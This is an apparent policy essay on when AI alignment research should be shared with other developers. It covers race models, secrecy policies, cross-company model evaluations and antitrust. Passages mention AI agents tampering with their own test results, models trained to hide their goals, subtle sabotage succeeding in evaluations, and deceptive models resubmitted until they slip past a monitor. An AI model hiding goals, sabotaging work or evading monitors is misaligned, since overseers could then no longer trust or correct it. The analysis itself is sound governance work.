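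The same critic made the strongest practical objection to secrecy. A group that doesn't publish partial solutions is betting that it can find a complete one without collaborators or outside criticism, and no alignment organisation is close to being able to do that. Kosoy similarly distinguished the "midgame", in which no single group is likely to reach safe AGI alone, from the "endgame", in which one might. She expected most results to be public in the midgame and secrecy to become more attractive as the endgame approached. Conjecture, despite its own secrecy, thinks 99 percent of ordinary ideas are useful only as input to other people's thinking, and so are worth nothing unless someone shares them.

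The disagreement comes down to a few estimates:

| Estimate | Supports openness | Supports silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much today's alignment research helps | It solves real parts of the problem | Almost none of it touches the hard part |
| How much it adds to capabilities | Little, compared with deliberate work on capabilities | A great deal, because alignment researchers have unusually valuable insights |
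| How many groups a solution will take | Many, building on and criticising one another | One small group could finish alone |
| What companies would do without the result | Build powerful AI anyway | Wait until they had something that looked like a solution |

Nobody has measured any of these well. The leading developers' behaviour in 2026 gives some support to sharing on the last one. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training after serious failures, but only for weeks, and both then released stronger models. Withholding a safeguard in the hope that its absence will stop such a company probably won't work.

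The case for general silence also depends heavily on the first estimate. If most alignment research were useless for alignment and helpful for capabilities, hiding the results would be an odd response, because researchers could avoid the risk of leaks by working on something else. Kosoy thought people usually shouldn't start work they would have to keep secret. She made exceptions for results whose dangers become clear only later, and for dangerous knowledge that is still worth having if it can be contained.

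## Deciding about organisations that fail the conditions

A holder that applies its conditions strictly may end up sharing alignment research with the developers that need it least. Suppose two companies ask for a method that catches AI agents tampering with their own test results. The first already looks for tampering and once stopped a training run after finding some. The second has no safety team and will release its agents next month. Only the first meets the holder's conditions, but the second company's agents are more likely to hurt somebody.

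The decision rule counts only the harm that sharing would add, so it doesn't automatically exclude the second company. But the holder still has to estimate how much good its result can do if a careless organisation uses it, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about that.

### The argument from odds

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an investor begs a security professional to advise Mr Topaz, whose drone company ignores security. The investor argues that even raising his chance of building a secure system from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable to the countries that need the drones. The professional answers that help multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If she could give him a few tips without offending him, she might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and his chance would still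 round to 0 percent. She thinks a project with a 15 percent chance would be worth the trouble, because help might raise that to 30 or even 80 percent.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 15 percent chance means odds of 15/85, or about 0.18. Multiplying those odds by five gives about 0.88, which is a chance of 0.88 / (1 + 0.88), or about 47 percent.

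| Chance of success before help | After the odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 5 in a million | 0.0004 |
| 1 percent | 4.8 percent | 3.8 |
| 15 percent | 47 percent | 32 |
| 50 percent | 83 percent | 33 |
| 90 percent | 98 percent | 8 |

On this argument, help should go to groups that already have a reasonable chance of success. Help also does less for a project that is nearly certain to succeed than for one with a 15 percent chance.

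The argument assumes that careless projects are hopeless, but Yudkowsky made up the one-in-a-million figure for a fictional company. If a careless developer's true chance is 1 percent, the same help does almost 10,000 times as much good, and ten such developers would together gain more than one developer at 15 percent. A holder cannot learn from an interview whether a company's chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

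It also assumes that success is all or nothing. The professional allows an exception for software that can't do much damage. She asks whether Mr Topaz's drones carry only a little of the company's cash, and whether the company could refund every customer after a bad day, but neither is true. Some researchers think AI failures may also vary in severity. The closer a system's goals are to ours, the less harm it may do by pursuing them to extremes, so a small improvement to a bad system would still be worth something. Anyone who expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone can't assume this.

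The professional is also deciding how to spend her own time. She says people have to triage their efforts, and she can't give somebody else the hour she spends with Mr Topaz. A written result is different because the holder can send it to a second organisation with almost no extra effort. The argument from odds is therefore a good guide to where a holder should send its best engineer, but it isn't a reason to refuse anyone a document.

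Another passage in the dialogue does give a reason. The investor hopes that careful projects might work so cleanly that they finish first. The professional replies that if everybody has the same tools, a careless team can always turn a fast, careful method into an even faster careless one. She also denies that anyone can add security to a finished product, such as by spending a few days putting a password lock on an operating system, because every part an attacker could reach has to be robust. A careless recipient may therefore adopt a method for its speed and leave out the precautions that make it safe.

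### One success or one failure

Whether help should go to the most promising developer also depends on how many developers need to align an AGI. If the first project to do so stops everyone else from building a dangerous one, as Yudkowsky expects, one success is enough, and it makes sense to help whoever is closest to succeeding.

Some AI strategists compare developers to people racing through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the racers. If the risk works this way, helping a careless developer prevents more harm than helping a careful one. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 30 percent chance, independently. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69 percent. An alignment result that halves the careful developer's risk hardly changes that figure, while one that halves the careless developer's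 risk raises it to 83 percent.

Even if one success is enough, the most careful developer may not be the one that achieves it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company has a 10 percent chance of building an aligned AGI and a rival has a 4 percent chance. When the first company builds and tests its system, the tests go badly four times out of five and its confidence falls to 2 percent. One time in five they go well and its confidence rises to 42 percent. The first company therefore usually has less confidence in its own system than in the rival's attempt. It might then prefer to let the rival go first, and would be glad to have shared what it knew. The strategists who make this argument have reasonably trustworthy rivals in mind, and the argument gives little support for sharing with a company whose chance is one in a million.

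These calculations assume that the recipient uses the result properly. The professional complains that Mr Topaz wouldn't, so a holder has to ask which results are useful to someone who doesn't take the danger seriously.

### Selective sharing

The strategists who use the minefield comparison recommend considering the type of information as well as who would receive it. They suggest quite wide sharing of technical insights about reducing misalignment, such as safety techniques that have worked well. They would be more selective about sharing demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous AI could become, and they wouldn't share a powerful model's weights with anyone who might misuse them.

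Some information lowers risk even when careless developers get it, because they can act on it without becoming more careful in general. If a company learns where security holes and misalignment tend to come from, it may patch the holes and change how it trains its models, if only to protect its product. Weights are more dangerous because they are nearly all one needs to run the finished system. Someone who steals them can skip the expensive training and deploy a system that its developer was still holding back. Impressive demonstrations fall in between. They may persuade a company that the danger is real, but they also show rivals which abilities to aim for and may make them race harder.

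Even if building a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than building a dangerous one, some of the many developers might not make that effort. Sharing a technique that reduces this extra effort might lead a few more of them to build safe systems.

The same strategists admit that these categories overlap because of spillover. They would sometimes share dual-purpose results only with cautious developers, but leave open how to decide who counts as cautious. They advise AI companies to start practising now with an internal process for deciding what to release, instead of a rule to publish everything or nothing. They expect the first attempts to be clumsy.

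A holder can deal with some of the overlap by dividing a result into parts. The divisions below are my judgements and assume a recipient that lacks a security mindset but does not want to cause harm.

| What the holder has found | What it can give a careless developer | What it should keep back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A type of reward that teaches models to deceive | The type of reward, the signs of deception and a way to avoid it | The deceptive model, if it is powerful |
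| A test for dangerous abilities | A warning that the developer's model failed, and on what sort of task | Techniques for getting the strongest performance out of a model |
| A monitor that catches sabotage by AI agents | The monitor, with a list of what it misses | Details of how the holder made its own agents more capable |
| A training method that makes agents follow long instructions reliably | Known ways in which similar methods fail | The method |
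| A theory of why learning works | Any specific warning that follows from it | The theory |

One check is to imagine that the recipient ignores every precaution that comes with the result. A warning about a faulty reward would then have no effect, so sharing it would do no harm. A reliable training method would still improve the recipient's product. The monitor is a harder case, because an incautious developer may ignore the list of gaps and be falsely reassured by the rest. I would share it with a company that will release its agents anyway, but not with one that is waiting for a monitor before releasing them.

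### Nuclear locks

Governments have faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the episode, citing a historical study of such transfers by Jeffrey Ding, and gives two conditions that made it possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

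Neither condition required the Americans to trust Soviet aims. An unauthorised Soviet detonation could have started a war whatever the leaders in Moscow wanted, so the United States protected itself by making its enemy's weapons safer. If the Americans had required recipients to be committed to the common good, the Soviet Union would hardly have qualified.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers whether the United States might do something similar for Chinese AI. It draws another lesson from the nuclear case: a history of contact between technical experts can be critical to later cooperation. But it warns that help with safety must not also advance China's AI capabilities. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and concentrate on risk-management procedures or incident reporting.

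This caution makes sense because a lock is an unusually easy safety device to share. It doesn't make the explosion more powerful, and a government has its own reasons to want its weapons under control. RLHF makes a model more useful, so it would be a poor candidate for sharing in the same way. A modern monitoring system may also be too complicated to explain without describing the AI agents it watches. The alignment results most like the lock are the simple ones that restrain a system without making it more useful. Even then, an organisation that receives a design may not install it.

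Contact between experts can outlast official cooperation, at least for a while. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and other global threats, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US–Chinese engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met in July 2026 for two days of unofficial talks, part of a series that began in 2018. They met outside Beijing, at a joint training centre the two countries had opened ten years earlier. An AI developer that can't yet share a method with a foreign rival could still keep its researchers in touch with the rival's, so that it has somebody to call with an urgent warning.

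### When safety help makes a race more dangerous

A holder may also worry about what its result will do to a race between developers. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a mathematical model of two states competing to develop a powerful technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is

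*k* = *x* − *s*

Higher performance gives a better chance of winning. The chance that the first state wins is

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *m* is how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, a state wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5, and more than 99 percent of the time if *m* is 50. The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both sides equally. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − *η*. The number *η*, called enmity, measures how much a state minds losing.

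In most versions of the model, a more decisive race is more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. The danger also depends on the gap between the rivals. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both sides know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by *η*, capped at 1. With *η* at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses complete safety. At a gap of 0.45 the risk of disaster is 50 percent, and at 0.09 it is 90 percent.

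Alignment research can spill over into capabilities. If a result also makes the weaker developer more capable, the gap shrinks and the leader cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. But the same result may make safety cheaper for both developers. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* asks whether AI systems would become safer if researchers found a cheap way to align many of them and told every relevant company and government.

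A simple extension of the extreme case shows how the two effects work against each other. Suppose each unit of safety reduces performance by *c* units instead of one. The leader's safety level is then the gap divided by *cη*. The numbers below are invented, and *η* is again 0.9.

| What sharing does | Gap | Cost of safety, *c* | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, because the holder keeps the result | 0.45 | 1 | 50 percent |
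| Halves the cost of safety | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 percent |
| Halves the cost and narrows the gap slightly | 0.36 | 0.5 | 20 percent |
| Halves the cost and narrows the gap a lot | 0.18 | 0.5 | 60 percent |

In this simple case, sharing lowers the risk only if it reduces the resources needed for safety by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap between the developers. A result that halves those resources can still do harm if it lets the weaker developer catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks, gives another reason to consider the gap. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

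Sharing can also reveal how far the holder has got. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but take more risks when they learn that they are close. Open knowledge of each other's capabilities is therefore safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. With the values that the researchers plot, secrecy becomes safer when *m* is about 6.

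Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States built its own quickly. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans learned that their own delayed satellite programme was behind, and President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, made the programme a priority. Both examples fit the model, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

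The likely loser needs to be safe too. In another version of the model, both states' choices affect the risk of disaster, as they would if both tested dangerous systems during the race. Each state then invests less in safety, because part of the benefit depends on its rival. If both states' choices matter equally, *η* is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, safety investment can fall to 55 percent of what it would be if only the winner's choices mattered. This supports giving safety help to a developer that will probably finish second, provided the help doesn't also make it a serious contender.

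Favouring the more careful competitor isn't certain to improve safety either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studied subsidies for computing power and found that subsidising safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably promote safety when they are only a little more careful than their competitors. Sharing an alignment result helps a developer in a different way, but the holder should still expect little safety benefit from giving it to the slightly more careful of two similar companies.

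Rivals may do better by making a deal. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides are better off keeping it. A holder of several results could similarly offer a company useful safety techniques if the company gives up a particularly dangerous project.

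These models leave out careless developers who, like Mr Topaz, don't see the risk they are taking. The states in the models know the risk and accept it in order to win. A warning would therefore be worthless to a state in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but it might change what a real company does. This makes the models more informative about training methods and other tools than about warnings.

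### Technical cooperation between rival states

Bucknall and colleagues examined which areas of technical AI safety are suitable for cooperation between hostile governments, researchers and companies. They used four criteria, asking whether cooperation could:

- advance the most capable AI systems in the world;
- help a rival's AI more than one's own;
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks;
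- give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then applied these criteria to four areas. They considered verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not rank the areas further.

| Area | Why it may be suitable | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification: checking claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | It confirms what a developer says and usually does nothing to improve the system | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a rival may hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
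| Protocols: agreed procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | Governments may shape the standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | It can make results compatible and spread costs | People can use general tools to build stronger systems, or tamper with them |
| Evaluations: tests of what a system can do and how safe it is | Tests of false or biased answers reveal little that is sensitive | Tests of hacking ability may reveal secrets, and methods for getting a model's best performance may improve it |

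The last problem can arise when an evaluator shares even a small prompting trick with a rival, because the trick can make the rival's models more capable. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and developers of some reasoning models later put this instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives.

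The risk also varies a good deal within each area. For example, governments can compare software for running evaluations without exchanging the dangerous tests. Developing verification tools in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make it harder to hide a back door. Bucknall and colleagues leave out the specific benefits of each area, so a holder can use their judgement to see where cooperation is least risky, but not where it would do the most good.

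Their categories fit quite well with selective sharing. Both favour sharing knowledge of how accidents happen, which is consistent with RAND's preference for incident reporting. The categories also include material that rival developers can exchange even if they keep secrets poorly. For instance, standards for protecting model weights can help a company with poor security without revealing anyone's weights or details of their defences.

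Withholding results from a whole country would be difficult. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. Since 2017, China has been the most frequent foreign partner on American AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. A holder that refuses a result to a Chinese company should therefore check who its own researchers write papers with.

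### When a failed condition should not stop sharing

These cases assume that the result, or the part of it that the holder releases, adds little to capabilities.

- The recipient lacks security mindset, and the holder has found a specific fault in a system the recipient already uses. It should tell the recipient about the fault and how to repair it.
- The recipient has poor closure, but the result would do more good than harm if everyone had it.
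- The recipient has poor operational security, and the result is advice on how to protect weights or research.
- The recipient has narrow or hostile aims, and the result prevents accidents that would hurt outsiders without making the system more useful for those aims, as the nuclear locks did.
- The recipient is a rival government or company, and the result lets each side check whether the other is keeping a safety agreement.
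- The recipient fails several conditions but will deploy a dangerous system within weeks whatever the holder does, and the result is a safeguard that it can install in that time.

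## Setting the terms on which a result is shared

The holder of a result can help another organisation without giving it everything. In the earlier example, a company wants a small laboratory's method for checking a network's goals. Between refusing and publishing, the laboratory has at least five options, listed here from least to most revealing.

| Arrangement | What the company gets | Harm it limits | What it costs |
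| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A warning without the method | "This type of reward teaches models to hide their goals" | Spillover, and leaks of the method | The company can't check the claim and may ignore it |
| Running the method for the company | A verdict on each model | Spillover | The laboratory's time; the company has to expose its models |
| Access for named people | The method, for a few engineers | Leaks | The engineers can't ask colleagues for help |
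| Release after a delay | The method, some months later | Racing, and early use by careless developers | Careful developers wait too |
| Full transfer | The method, the code and the right to adapt them | Only what the contract forbids and somebody can detect | The laboratory loses control |

A warning is useful only if the company believes it, but the laboratory can prove its skill without explaining the method. The company could secretly train five of ten models to hide their goals, then ask the laboratory to pick them out. A random guess would have a 1 in 252 chance of identifying all five. However, passing the test would reveal that a method exists, and the company could then look for it. Conjecture keeps even its interest in a published technique for training networks faster secret, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique.

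If the laboratory runs the method itself, it should limit how often a company can submit a model for testing. Suppose the method misses a deceptive model 5 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. A company that keeps adjusting such a model and resubmitting it has a 64 percent chance of getting a deceptive version past the test within 20 attempts. This can happen even if its engineers don't mean to cheat, because they only have to keep the version that passes.

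### Waiting before release

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes a procedure for delaying a release. Researchers write their paper as usual, give it a verifiable date and store it encrypted, with a short statement of why they are holding it back. They publish when another team publishes something sufficiently similar. If nobody does within a set time, they may publish anyway. The date lets them prove that they made the discovery first. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he announced his law of springs as an anagram.

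Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has drawbacks. The two teams will probably share the credit, somebody has to judge what counts as similar, and safety researchers may get useful results late. They suggest letting a team appeal if early publication would do more good than harm. They designed the procedure mainly for findings that intensify races, such as new network designs, so a team holding alignment research might need to appeal quite often.

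They also point out that a holder can release tomorrow what it withholds today, but can never take back what it has released. This is a reason to start with one of the less revealing arrangements. Suppose the laboratory is 64 percent confident in the company, and the full method would do 4 units of good in the right hands and 2 units of harm in the wrong ones. Leaving leaks aside, sharing it now is worth

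0.64 × 4 − 0.36 × 2 = 1.84

A six-month trial would show the laboratory what the company is like but lose a quarter of the benefit. The laboratory would then share only if the trial went well, so the trial is worth 0.64 × 3 = 1.92. If the possible harm were 1 unit, sharing now would be worth 2.20 and the trial would be a mistake. Waiting also can't be undone if the company releases a dangerous model in the meantime.

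### Conjecture's policy as a procedure

Sharing a result only with named people requires rules about who can add a name. Conjecture published a full set of such rules in July 2022, covering information that could speed up the arrival of AGI.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to move it to the next level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator |
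| Private | Named groups, such as two organisations | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Everyone | There is no wider level |

At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and what they may tell others. The company classifies whole projects where it can, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than many. This makes some harmless material secret too.

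Conjecture's coordinator, its chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to every project. When two organisations work together, both coordinators have access to the joint project, and the organisations agree on at least one adjudicator whom both trust. Suppose the laboratory gives its method to five engineers at the company, which then wants to add a sixth. Under Conjecture's rules, a member raises this with the project leader and then tells everyone on the list, including the laboratory's researchers, so that they can object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. Conjecture doesn't explain what happens when two coordinators disagree, but the adjudicator would be the obvious choice to settle it.

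Conjecture dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders. The coordinator judges whether a leak was intentional, or a deputy does if the coordinator is the suspect. Honest mistakes are treated more leniently so that people report them quickly. But a laboratory can't dismiss another company's staff. With outsiders, Conjecture relied on reputation, reasoning that alignment is a small field where nobody would forget a betrayal. That may deter a small research group, but a large company depends much less on its reputation in the field. Anyone sharing a result with a large company should add a contract with financial penalties, though these can't make a leaked method secret again.

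In one of the policy's examples, a researcher at an informal gathering describes an idea close to a secret project. Conjecture's employee may listen but not discuss the project, even if the two may never meet again. An employee who accidentally reveals a secret should tell the project leader and coordinator before contacting the people who heard it. Conjecture prefers to share secrets aloud, and recommends view-only copies of documents because an editable file may preserve deleted text in its history. Speech works better for sharing an idea than a technical method, which engineers can hardly use without written instructions.

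Conjecture also recognised that secrecy can make people lonely and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to reveal secrets. It considered giving everyone some non-secret work and letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a project but not the details.

The rules make it easy to create a secret and hard to end one. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal, but a single member can stop the project from moving to the less restrictive "private" level. Outside critics worried that the policy gave the chief executive too much power. If nobody else can see all the projects, the staff can't judge whether the company as a whole is making AI more dangerous. They also found it hard to assess Conjecture's later research plans because the company withheld the details.

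Conjecture designed the policy to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left defence against spies to other policies. An organisation that copies the policy therefore has to check the recipient's operational security as well.

Conjecture has kept the policy online, though this doesn't show whether employees follow it. The version of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) online in December 2024 gives job titles instead of the names of Leahy's deputies. It still requires approval from trusted outsiders but no longer suggests who they might be. The original post, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, was still on the company's website in August 2026. Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt similar policies, but later reported that many had praised the idea and none had publicly committed to it.

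### Passing a result on

Even a recipient that respects the access list may have staff who think the result is harmless and see no reason to be discreet. Some alignment researchers have discussed a norm of not repeating what someone told you if that person thinks spreading the idea would be dangerous, even if you find the worry absurd.

The argument for the norm starts from how much researchers disagree about AI risk. One of them may be right even though nearly everyone else finds that person's view ridiculous. If people repeat whatever seems harmless to them, dangerous ideas will get out too. Or researchers will protect themselves by confiding only in those who already agree with them, and each group will hear only its own opinions.

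The norm has an exception for anything you already knew or later discover independently. Without it, a stranger could forbid you to mention common knowledge by calling it a dangerous secret. Even with the exception, hearing a secret under this norm doesn't make you more likely to spread it.

One critic thought the norm's original wording still gave strangers a veto. If Alice told you about her own research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was dangerous, you would have to keep it secret for Bob's sake. Some people think almost everything is dangerous. The norm's author replied that only the person who told you an idea can require you to keep it secret, and added a time limit to the rule. If you would have learned the idea by some later date without that person's help, you have to keep it secret only until then.

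It is hard to know when you would have found something on your own. A hint can steer your research until you rediscover the idea and sincerely believe you found it independently. In a formal exchange, the company could give the adjudicator a sealed, dated summary of its related work before reading the laboratory's method. The adjudicator could then settle most later disputes about what the company already knew.

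The norm doesn't stop a recipient from using the idea to build a stronger system, so the holder has to restrict use separately. The terms should also leave the recipient free to report a serious danger to a regulator. Otherwise, a company could share an embarrassing safety result widely in confidence and so prevent anyone from warning the public.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

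In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own alignment tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Each company came close to running its methods on the other's behalf. Anthropic tested for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI (2025) presented the exercise as a way to keep testing models against new scenarios. Anthropic also wanted to help the field establish good practice (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*).

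Anthropic and OpenAI could each have bought access to the other's public models without an agreement. The agreement gave them permission to test those models. As part of it, VentureBeat reports, both companies relaxed protections outside the models, which let the testers see more of how the models themselves behaved. Each company learned how its models did on tests it hadn't designed. In one shared set of sabotage tasks, for example, Anthropic's Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage more often than OpenAI's models. Neither company had to hand over weights or show the other an unreleased system.

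The same terms limited what the companies could find out. Anthropic did not test one OpenAI model, o3-pro, because it didn't work with Anthropic's usual tools. By the time the findings came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. An exchange that covers only public models also can't catch failures in internal testing, like those of summer 2026. The embedded evaluators who began work that autumn can see more of a company's internal work, but they come from outside organisations. A developer will probably let a nonprofit watch its training runs long before it lets a rival.

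### What the FrontierMath terms left out

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows what can go wrong when a test's creator shares it with a developer, although it measures capability rather than alignment. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development, but this became public only when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December 2024 and announced a score of just over 25 percent. A contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding.

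The terms, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, were as follows:

- OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to give the questions and answers to anybody else.
- For a further set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI was still completing, OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

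OpenAI had also promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the material. Fortune (2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised for the late disclosure and explained that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing sooner. Epoch AI's clarification adds that it had been free to tell contributors that the work had a sponsor. Besiroglu wrote in reply to the contractor that openness with contributors should have been a "non-negotiable part" of the deal.

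OpenAI reportedly denied that it had used the problems to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Outsiders had no good way to check this, because the promise was verbal and they couldn't see what the company trained on. The set of 50 problems offers a partial check. A model that can really solve 25 percent of such problems should get about 12 or 13 of them right, and would get six or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. A very low score would therefore suggest that the model had seen the other answers, provided that both sets were equally difficult. Fifty problems are too few to expose a small deception, though. If the model's true level were 20 percent, it would get about ten right, which a model at 25 percent could easily score by chance.

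A holder that shares an alignment test can improve on these terms. It can put the training ban in writing, keep some questions to itself, and tell all contributors who funded the test and who will see it. Epoch AI promised something like the last step for future collaborations, according to The Decoder.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers have a more formal arrangement for exchanging warnings. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement that Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as covering three kinds of information:

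- weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get round safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons or hacking, and the ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, including threat detection, model testing and safety research. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that this narrow scope brings together the technical teams who need the information. It warns that companies will share less if they fear that doing so will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

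Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about security flaws, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May 2026, the forum reported that the first year of its programme had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it didn't describe any of them in detail and had an interest in presenting the programme as a success. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody checks how members use the information or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

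A rule that shared information may be used only for safety is also hard to apply. A company may fine-tune a model on examples of successful attacks and end up with a safer product that sells better, and the agreement appears to allow this. The rule is more useful for forbidding clear misuse, such as copying a rival's dangerous capability. An organisation sharing a new training method couldn't rely on it, because the same training run would serve both safety and commercial purposes.

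Careless laboratories are also less likely than careful ones to belong to the forum. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which received failing grades in the summer 2026 safety index, are not members. The forum announced in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, but its director, Meserole (2026), still listed the same six members in testimony that June. An organisation with an urgent warning for everyone would have to contact non-members itself.

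### What competition law allows

Competing companies must also consider which terms are legal. Lawyers distinguish between exchanging technical information and agreeing on how to run the business. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques to sharing information about cyberattacks. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that well-designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to break competition law. They were referring to technical details, not prices, output or strategic plans.

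Agreements about the pace of development are riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis from October 2026, warns that authorities or plaintiffs could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation. It adds that a law on cooperative research offers only partial protection. The consumers suing over an alleged slowdown claim that it may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

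The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for safety work, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies could cooperate without one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect large companies from new rivals. The head of the Justice Department's competition division invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* similarly reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them.

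The question was still open in mid-November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough. New official guidance could reassure companies, but it would govern only which cases the agencies pursue. Private plaintiffs could still sue, though courts might find the guidance persuasive.

When the holder of a result competes with the recipient, some terms are legally much safer than others. The holder can share a technical finding, limit how the recipient uses it, and let the recipient make its own product decisions. It should not share release dates or investment plans. Giving a competitor a safety technique in return for abandoning or delaying a model might reduce risk, but it looks more like an agreement to restrict output.

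Selective sharing also carries a legal risk. If several leading developers share a safeguard among themselves but refuse it to a smaller competitor, that competitor may accuse them of trying to exclude it from the market. Written criteria, applied consistently to every applicant, would make the refusal easier to defend. "An adequate security mindset" would be a weak criterion unless the developers could show what it meant.

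### When the terms are failing

A holder should decide in advance what counts as a warning sign, because a recipient will usually have an innocent explanation for each one. These examples assume the holder has shared a method or a test under terms like those above.

| Sign | What the holder can do |
| --- | --- |
| The recipient stops sending the access list, or new names appear without discussion | Send nothing more until the coordinators have accounted for everyone |
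| The recipient's model does far better on the shared questions than on the ones the holder kept back | Stop relying on the test and write a new one |
| The recipient publishes something very similar | Ask the adjudicator to compare it with the recipient's sealed summary |
| An AI assistant can explain the method to an employee who isn't on the list | Have the recipient remove the assistant's access and check who has asked about the method |
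| The recipient wants an exception for a product, or a new owner wants to renegotiate | Treat it as a new request and repeat the checks |

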